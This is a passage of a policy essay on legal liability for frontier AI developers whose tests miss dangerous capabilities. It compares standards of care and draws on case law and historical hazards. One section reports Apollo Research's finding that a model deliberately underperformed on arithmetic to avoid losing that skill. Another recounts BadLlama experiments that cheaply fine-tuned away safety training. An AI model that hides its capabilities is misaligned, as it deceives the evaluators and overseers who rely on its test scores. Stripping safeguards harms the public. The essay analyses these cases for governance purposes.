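Another hypothetical shows how much the choice of standard matters. A European developer tests a model in March, gets a score of 42 and releases the model at the end of June. In February, researchers in South Korea had published a free paper in English describing a scaffold that would have raised the score to 63. No developer had used it. An attacker later uses the scaffold to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient is hurt.

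| Standard | Verdict on the developer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common practice | Passes | No other developer used the scaffold |
| The Code's state of the art | Probably fails | Research can set the standard even if the industry ignores it |
| Best available techniques (BAT) | Probably passes | One paper does not show that a technique is ready for the whole sector |
| Development-risk defence | Probably loses the defence | An accessible paper showed how to discover the danger |

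The verdicts differ because common practice requires other developers to have adopted the scaffold and BAT requires it to be mature, while the other two standards can count a method as soon as researchers publish it. The date does not explain the difference, since the paper existed before both the test and the release.

The first verdict would not settle an American negligence case, because courts there can require more than common practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the tugboat ruling to show this.

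The verdict under the Code is uncertain because it rests on a single paper. The developer would have a weaker case if several teams had reproduced the result. Under BAT, experts would probably list the scaffold as an emerging technique. That could change if one developer used it successfully, though the experts would still have to check that it suited other developers.

If the developer lost the development-risk defence, the patient would still have to prove the rest of the claim, and the loss would not mean that the developer had broken a testing rule. The developer might argue that the paper concerned a different model, and the court would then have to decide whether the paper made the danger discoverable in this one.

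The date would matter if the paper had come out in May. On the natural reading of the EU AI Act, the developer had to use state-of-the-art methods when it tested the model in March, before the paper existed. The Code might still require a reassessment if the developer learned that the scaffold undermined its conclusions. The development-risk defence depends on the state of knowledge on the release date, so the May paper would count.

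The developer would breach the model duty whether the paper appeared in February or May, unless the developer had recorded a good reason for leaving the scaffold out. The expiry date would not matter, because a proper test would have shown the model to be above the dangerous level from the beginning.

### Would the duty become a checklist?

Developers given a list of methods may be tempted to complete it and stop. Kierans and colleagues describe research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. Serious safety problems persisted there despite formal compliance, and the system encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge". An elicitation team could similarly run each listed scaffold once with default settings, record a low score and investigate no further.

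Checklists are good at catching simple omissions, which even experienced teams make. Anthropic's early evaluations lacked two well-known techniques, and a checklist would probably have caught both omissions. The regulator could also use the reference model to detect a team that ran the right scaffold badly, because it would know what score a good team could get, and it could rerun some tests without warning.

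A checklist still can't cover behaviour nobody has thought of. The Code therefore also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, and the model duty could reserve a fifth of the testing budget for it. This would only reduce the problem, since an inspector may struggle to distinguish a thorough search that found nothing from a cursory one. The possibility of paying damages gives the developer another reason to search properly.

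### Would sharing methods help attackers?

A technique that helps testers get more hacking ability out of a model also helps criminals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". A public register of the best methods might save attackers a lot of work.

Many of the most effective elicitation techniques are general, such as larger token budgets, repeated attempts and coding scaffolds. Companies publish or sell these for ordinary work, so attackers can already get them, and keeping them off a public register would mainly weaken the tests. The sensitive methods are narrower, such as fine-tuning a model on a collection of working attacks. For these, the public entry could give only the date and the type of task, and the regulator could share the details with developers in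 confidence.

The Code already provides a basis for this. It encourages developers to share evaluation methods, and they can show that their results are reproducible by, for example, securely giving the AI Office their elicitation techniques. Developers generally can't delay publication of outside evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days unless publication would materially increase systemic risk. A register could use the same exception.

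Confidential sharing can go wrong too. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators who work for several companies might accidentally carry secrets from one to another. They suggest precautions from other industries, including temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, and on-site reading rooms. These would help protect a register, but a central collection of dangerous methods would still attract thieves.

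Developers might also refuse to contribute their private methods, because a shared method might help competitors improve their commercial products. The model duty does remove one reason for secrecy. A developer's private methods already count in its own tests, so sharing one would raise the standard only for its competitors. Even so, the regulator would probably have to make sharing compulsory.

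## What a dated standard does not protect against

A developer can fully meet a dated standard and still release a model that later hurts people. The safety margin and expiry date in the model duty reduce this risk, but if developers are judged only by what testers could have done at the time, nobody will be responsible for some of the harm.

### Who pays when nobody could have known

Under the European rules, if a producer proves the development-risk defence, the injured person gets nothing from the producer and has to rely on savings, insurance or the state. In the hospital example, that person is a patient who had no say in how the developer tested its model or whether to release it.

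Thalidomide shows how long the costs of such an injury can last. Its German maker, Grünenthal, withdrew the drug in November 1961 and agreed in 1970 to pay the victims 100 million marks. A public foundation added government money to this. The company's money had run out by 1997, and taxpayers have covered most of the victims' pensions since then.

Grünenthal maintains that its testing of thalidomide met the industry standards of the 1950s. Izquierdo Grau writes that the company sold the drug without clinical trials on animals or people, which makes the harm look more like a result of too little effort than of the limits of the methods then available. The children's injuries were the same either way, but under a dated standard their compensation could have depended on which account was correct.

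Germany responded with the Medicines Act of 1976, which requires a drug company to compensate people for death or serious injury if its drug, used as intended, does more harm than medical science considers acceptable. The company cannot escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the harm when it sold the drug. It must also have insurance or a bank guarantee to cover the compensation.

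In return, the act limits what the company has to pay. The maximum lump sum is €600,000 for one person and €120 million for everyone injured by the same drug. If 4,000 people shared €120 million equally, each would get €30,000, which is very little for a lifelong disability.

Other countries have used the 1985 directive's option to exclude the defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for medicines and food, and France for products taken from the human body, such as blood. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have ended this option, but the member states insisted on keeping it.

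Article 18 of the European Union's new directive therefore lets governments keep an existing exclusion if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce a new one, but only for specific categories of products, and it must be proportionate and serve a public interest such as security or health. A government that proposes a new exclusion has to wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion.

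A country could probably use this power to remove the defence for AI models with systemic risk, a category the AI Act already defines. Izquierdo Grau warns that such choices could lead to unequal treatment. If an attack hurt patients in two countries, patients in only one of them might receive compensation.

Even without the defence, the patient would have to prove that the model was defective and caused the injury, and the developer might be bankrupt by then. Compulsory insurance would solve the bankruptcy problem. A compensation fund could help with both bankruptcy and proof, because it could pay victims even when nobody can tell which model an attacker used.

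The new directive allows such funds. Under Article 8(5), states may compensate people hurt by defective products when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money. Recital 11 also lets states run schemes for harm from products that are not defective, as some do for medicines. A levy on large AI developers could pay for a fund, but a flat levy would cost careful and careless developers the same. The fund could instead charge less to developers whose old test results hold up when someone repeats the tests with better methods.

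### Reasons not to look

A developer may also decide that it is better off not knowing what its model can do. Suppose it could spend €1 million inventing new elicitation methods, with a 10% chance of revealing a dangerous ability. The developer could then fix the problem for €5 million. If nobody found the ability, it would cause €50 million of harm.

expected benefit = 10% × (€50 million − €5 million) = €4.5 million

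A developer that had to pay for all the harm would do the research, because the expected benefit is well above the cost. If the defence protected the developer from liability for anything that existing methods could not reveal, the developer would save money by not doing the research, and the public would bear an expected loss of €5 million.

The New Jersey court used this argument in *Beshada*, and the economist Steven Shavell set it out in general terms in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Strict liability gives companies the right incentive to investigate risks, but a fault rule does so reliably only if courts also ask whether the company should have investigated more.

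Supporters of the defence argue that it encourages research, since a producer can use it only if the most advanced accessible knowledge would not have revealed the defect. The Rosselli Foundation, an Italian research institute, included this argument in a 2004 study for the European Commission. The study also concluded that the defence helps keep insurance costs stable and leaves companies more money for innovation.

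This argument is much stronger for existing methods than for new ones. A developer that wants to use the defence has a reason to read every paper on scaffolds, which would reduce its effort shortfall. It has no similar reason to invent a scaffold that would reveal more dangers, which would reduce the method gap.

The evidence on liability and research is indirect. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that among American manufacturers, higher liability costs were associated with more product research when those costs were low or moderate, and with less when they were very high. At the average level, liability raised research intensity by about 15%. But the study covered liability costs in general, not this defence, and product research is not the same as looking for dangers. Finland and Luxembourg are too small, and court cases about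 the defence too rare, to settle the matter.

The chemical industry shows how much can remain unknown when companies don't have to test their products. In 1998 the EPA checked the public data on about 3,000 chemicals that companies made in or imported into the United States in large quantities. It found none of the basic toxicity tests for 43% of them and a full set for only 7%. The law did not require most of these tests, and a company that paid for them would also have helped competitors selling the same chemical. Liability law discouraged testing too, because a person who blamed a chemical for an illness had to prove the connection, so missing data generally helped the seller.

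The European Union's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies to supply safety data before they can sell a chemical in large quantities, a principle known as "no data, no market". The model duty applies the same principle to elicitation, but it can only require methods that already exist.

The model duty may even discourage invention, because a developer that invents a better private method raises the standard for its own tests. Progress could slow if the few leading companies all decided not to look for better methods for this reason. The best remedy is probably to pay outsiders to look, and the levy could fund both independent research on elicitation and rewards for outsiders who demonstrate an ability that a developer missed.

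### When the whole field looks in the same place

The model duty compares each developer with the best evaluator, which helps only if at least one evaluator is looking for the right danger. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) examines 14 hazards that people recognised late or acted on too slowly, including the damage that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did to the ozone layer.

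Companies began selling CFCs for refrigerators around 1930. The gases did not burn, were not very poisonous and hardly reacted with anything, so they seemed ideal. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that CFCs are so stable that they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. For more than 40 years, a manufacturer could have passed every relevant safety test without learning of this danger.

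Even scientists studying the ozone layer at the time missed the worst of the damage. Their models predicted a gradual loss and left out reactions on the ice particles in polar clouds. Software processing satellite data flagged the very low readings over Antarctica as possible errors. Joe Farman and two British colleagues reported the ozone hole in 1985, using measurements from a much older type of ground-based instrument.

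No dated standard would have caught the problem before 1974, whether it was based on common practice, the best available techniques or the most advanced knowledge. Elicitation has a similar weakness because testers tend to use similar tools to look for the same few dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons.

Adding more testing teams helps only if they work differently. Suppose five teams each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss the ability is about 3%. If they all use the same method and make the same mistakes, the chance is still 50%.

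A regulator could therefore reserve some testing for people with unusual backgrounds and let them choose their own methods. The European Environment Agency also recommends looking for blind spots in research and, over the long term, monitoring health and the environment. For AI, monitoring would mean studying how people use a model after release. This can find dangers nobody thought to test for, but only after people have been exposed to them.

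### Later methods and published weights

An attacker can wait for better methods before using a model, and developers cannot recall published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of models with public weights, finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It also notes that users can fine-tune these models to bypass their safeguards.

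Llama 2 shows how soon this can happen. Meta published its weights in July 2023, after training the chat versions to refuse harmful requests. By the end of October, *BadLlama* (2023) had largely undone this training in one version for less than $200, with little effect on its general abilities. The following year, Dmitrii Volkov's *Badllama 3* used newer techniques to do the same to a small version of Llama 3 in one minute on a single processor. These experiments show how cheaply the safeguards a developer relies on can be removed, though they did not reveal new abilities.

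Hosting a model solves the problem only temporarily. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put models with public weights less than a year behind the leading hosted ones. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in its hosted model and restricts access, a model with public weights may have the same ability within a year.

The safety calculation is also much stricter for published weights. A hosted model's margin has to last only until the next test, but a published model has to stay below the dangerous level for as long as people use it:

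highest score for publication = dangerous level − margin − (monthly gain × months of use)

In the earlier example, the dangerous level was 60 tasks, the margin was 6, and better methods added 3 tasks a month. If people used the weights for a year, the model would have to score 60 − 6 − 36 = 18 or less for the developer to publish them. The model scored 42, so it would qualify only if better methods added no more than 1 task a month. In practice, the gains might slow as researchers moved on to newer models, and an old model adds little risk once attackers can freely download a better one.

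Liability law only partly covers this kind of harm. Under Article 13 of the new European directive, a developer's liability for a defective model is not reduced just because an attacker helped cause the damage, but the developer can still use the development-risk defence. The directive extends the usual ten-year limit on claims to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, but this extension does not cover model abilities that emerge late.

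The best protection is therefore a stricter decision about whether to publish a model's weights in the first place. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the country's AI rules. It also notes that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A country that restricts publication at home can still face attacks that use weights published abroad.

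### A model that hides what it can do

More elicitation effort usually reveals more of a model's ability when the model is trying to do well, but a larger budget may only produce more wrong answers if the model is deliberately doing badly.

Apollo Research (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave several models arithmetic problems along with documents about how people would use the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when the documents gave it a reason to do well, but 34% when they indicated that a high score would lead researchers to remove its arithmetic skills. The situation was artificial, and Apollo could see the difference only because it ran both versions.

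If a model hid an ability in a real test, its developer might use every method of the day and still get a misleading result. The usual safety margin would not help much, since 6 points would not cover the gap when a model that could score 99 scores 34. Further training might bring out the hidden ability, as it has in experiments, but those experiments don't guarantee that it would work in a real test.

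The best available answer is to rely less on the score. A developer can limit what the model can access, monitor what it does, and compare its test performance with its performance in ordinary work. These precautions are useful even if the model is more capable than it appeared in tests.

A model may also do badly because it assumes that a task is impossible. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview looked for better attacks on AES, a widely used encryption method. The model at first insisted that AES was too well studied for it to find anything. After a researcher told it that models tend to give up on this problem too soon, it rewrote its own scaffold to search for new ideas. After a few more encouraging messages, it found an attack on a weakened version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.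 A tester who accepted the model's first answer would have badly underestimated it.

### HAWK: a careful review overtaken

The same project shows how quickly a careful expert review can become outdated. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message is authentic, meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as the work of an international team that included Leiden researchers. The team entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

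Claude Mythos Preview then found a serious attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

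The reviewers knew about the general danger. Earlier research had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. But nobody knew whether this could be done until the model did it. One of the model's working copies had rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

Under a dated standard, the human reviewers did nothing wrong, because nobody in 2024 could have used this model. Their failure to find the flaw would count as a method gap. If a reviewer today missed the same flaw in a similar scheme, that would probably count as an effort shortfall, provided the reviewer had access to a suitable model and could afford to run it.

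HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published it, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attack harmed nobody because HAWK was not yet in use. NIST runs its competitions to find such flaws before organisations depend on a scheme, and NIST had other candidates. An AI developer has the same protection only if it can still withdraw its model when someone finds a danger that the tests missed.

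### The case for the defence

The development-risk defence has a good moral argument behind it. A developer that used every accessible method could have avoided the harm only by not releasing its model at all. A court that makes it pay anyway is punishing bad luck. People normally expect to know what the law requires before they act, and a developer cannot comply with a requirement to find a risk that no accessible method would reveal.

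Making the developer pay may not improve its testing. A larger penalty gives it a reason to use known methods properly, but negligence law already does that. For a danger that no known method can detect, the developer may simply raise its prices or buy more insurance.

The traditional reply, which the *Beshada* court also gave, is that strict liability is a way of spreading losses, not a punishment. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, traces this idea to the American judge Roger Traynor, who expected manufacturers to insure against injuries. But spreading losses works best when they are frequent, familiar and unrelated. Insurers find it hard to price a danger that nobody has identified, and because every copy of an AI model has the same weights, one undiscovered ability could lead to thousands of claims at once.

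Very high liability can also drive useful products off the market. In the early 1980s, American families brought many lawsuits over a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), two of the three domestic manufacturers stopped making it, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund that pays injured people without requiring proof of fault. A vaccine tax now finances the fund, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against.

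*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a sharp rise in liability risk for companies that supplied plastics for medical implants. Implant makers then produced far fewer new inventions, although the added risk fell on their suppliers. Companies that provide AI developers with computing power or data might likewise stop supplying them if courts could hold these companies liable for dangers they had no way of discovering.

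These arguments have kept the defence in place. Izquierdo Grau reports that, before the recent reform, most consumer and business organisations opposed removing it, though legal scholars were more divided. In Britain, the Law Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes to treat AI systems as products and to keep the existing defences, with changes for digital products. The consultation is open until 14 January 2027.

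Opponents doubt that weak liability is good for innovation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". That is a fair reply to a company that sold a badly made charger, but it does not address the hard case, because overheating is a known risk in chargers and manufacturers know how to test for it.

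The current European debate may not address the method gap either. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive. Wagner explains that the proposal would mainly have given claimants better access to evidence and made fault and causation easier to prove. But a developer that had done everything the methods of the day allowed would not have been at fault. Reviving the proposal would therefore help victims of an effort shortfall much more than victims of the method gap.

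The defence is most persuasive when a new kind of product causes a kind of harm nobody had imagined, and much less so when the type of danger is already known, as in the infected blood case. A developer that takes such a risk also earns the profits, while a hospital patient may get no benefit from the model.

### When the stakes justify a stricter rule

Nuclear law already bases liability on the outcome instead of the operator's effort. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if it was not at fault and could not have discovered the danger. The operator must also have insurance or another financial guarantee. Since 2022 the convention has required countries to set the operator's liability at €700 million or more for most installations, and a separate agreement adds public money in many of those countries.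 The new product liability directive does not apply to accidents covered by such conventions.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has proposed that American law treat the development of advanced AI as an "abnormally dangerous activity". People who carry out such activities, for example blasting with explosives, are liable for the resulting harm even if they took reasonable care. The rule would suit known types of danger, such as hacking, where careful testing cannot remove the risk. But courts normally apply it only if the activity creates a foreseeable risk, so it might not cover a danger nobody had imagined.

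A dated standard can limit strict liability too, as an English groundwater case shows. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), a tannery had spilled small amounts of solvent over many years. The solvent seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole about two kilometres away, and the company had to spend nearly £1 million on a new supply. The House of Lords held that the tannery was not liable, even under a rule of strict liability for dangerous substances, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills occurred.

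A law for AI could avoid this result by making developers liable for specified types of harm, whether or not the harm was foreseeable. Victims would still have to show which model caused their injury. Kierans and colleagues, who compare AI with nuclear power and other hazardous industries, warn that secrecy about safety measures and testing makes liability hard to establish. Such a law would therefore still need good records.

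Liability for outcomes becomes less effective when the possible damage exceeds what a developer could pay. Suppose releasing a model is worth €200 million to a developer with €10 billion in assets and no insurance, and there is a 1% chance that an undiscovered ability leads to a disaster.

| Damage from the disaster | Expected damage to the public | Most the developer can expect to pay | What the developer gains by releasing |
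|---|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | €10 million | €10 million | €200 million |
| €50 billion | €500 million | €100 million | €200 million |

In the first case, releasing the model and compensating any victims is a reasonable choice. In the second, the expected damage is more than the model is worth, but the developer would still gain from a release because the developer cannot lose more than its assets. Removing the development-risk defence would not change the developer's decision to release. A regulator would have to block the release or require stronger safeguards, even though the developer's tests had found nothing.

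The weak point of this reasoning is the 1%, because nobody can measure the probability that a model has an ability that no existing method reveals. A sufficiently pessimistic guess could justify banning almost anything, so a precautionary rule needs limits. It is easiest to justify when the possible harm is irreversible or too large to compensate, when there is evidence that similar models have dangerous abilities of that type, and when existing tests are known to miss them.

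Precaution also has drawbacks. Because Anthropic used a very capable model to look for weaknesses in HAWK, it found one before anyone relied on the scheme. A rule that kept such models from researchers might have left the flaw for a criminal or a hostile government to find later.

Regulators can reduce these costs by controlling how developers release a model instead of prohibiting its release. A developer could first give access to vetted researchers, then offer the model to customers on its own servers, and publish the weights only after a long period of use without serious surprises. If the researchers or customers discovered abilities that the original tests missed, the developer could still restrict the model because the weights would not yet be public.
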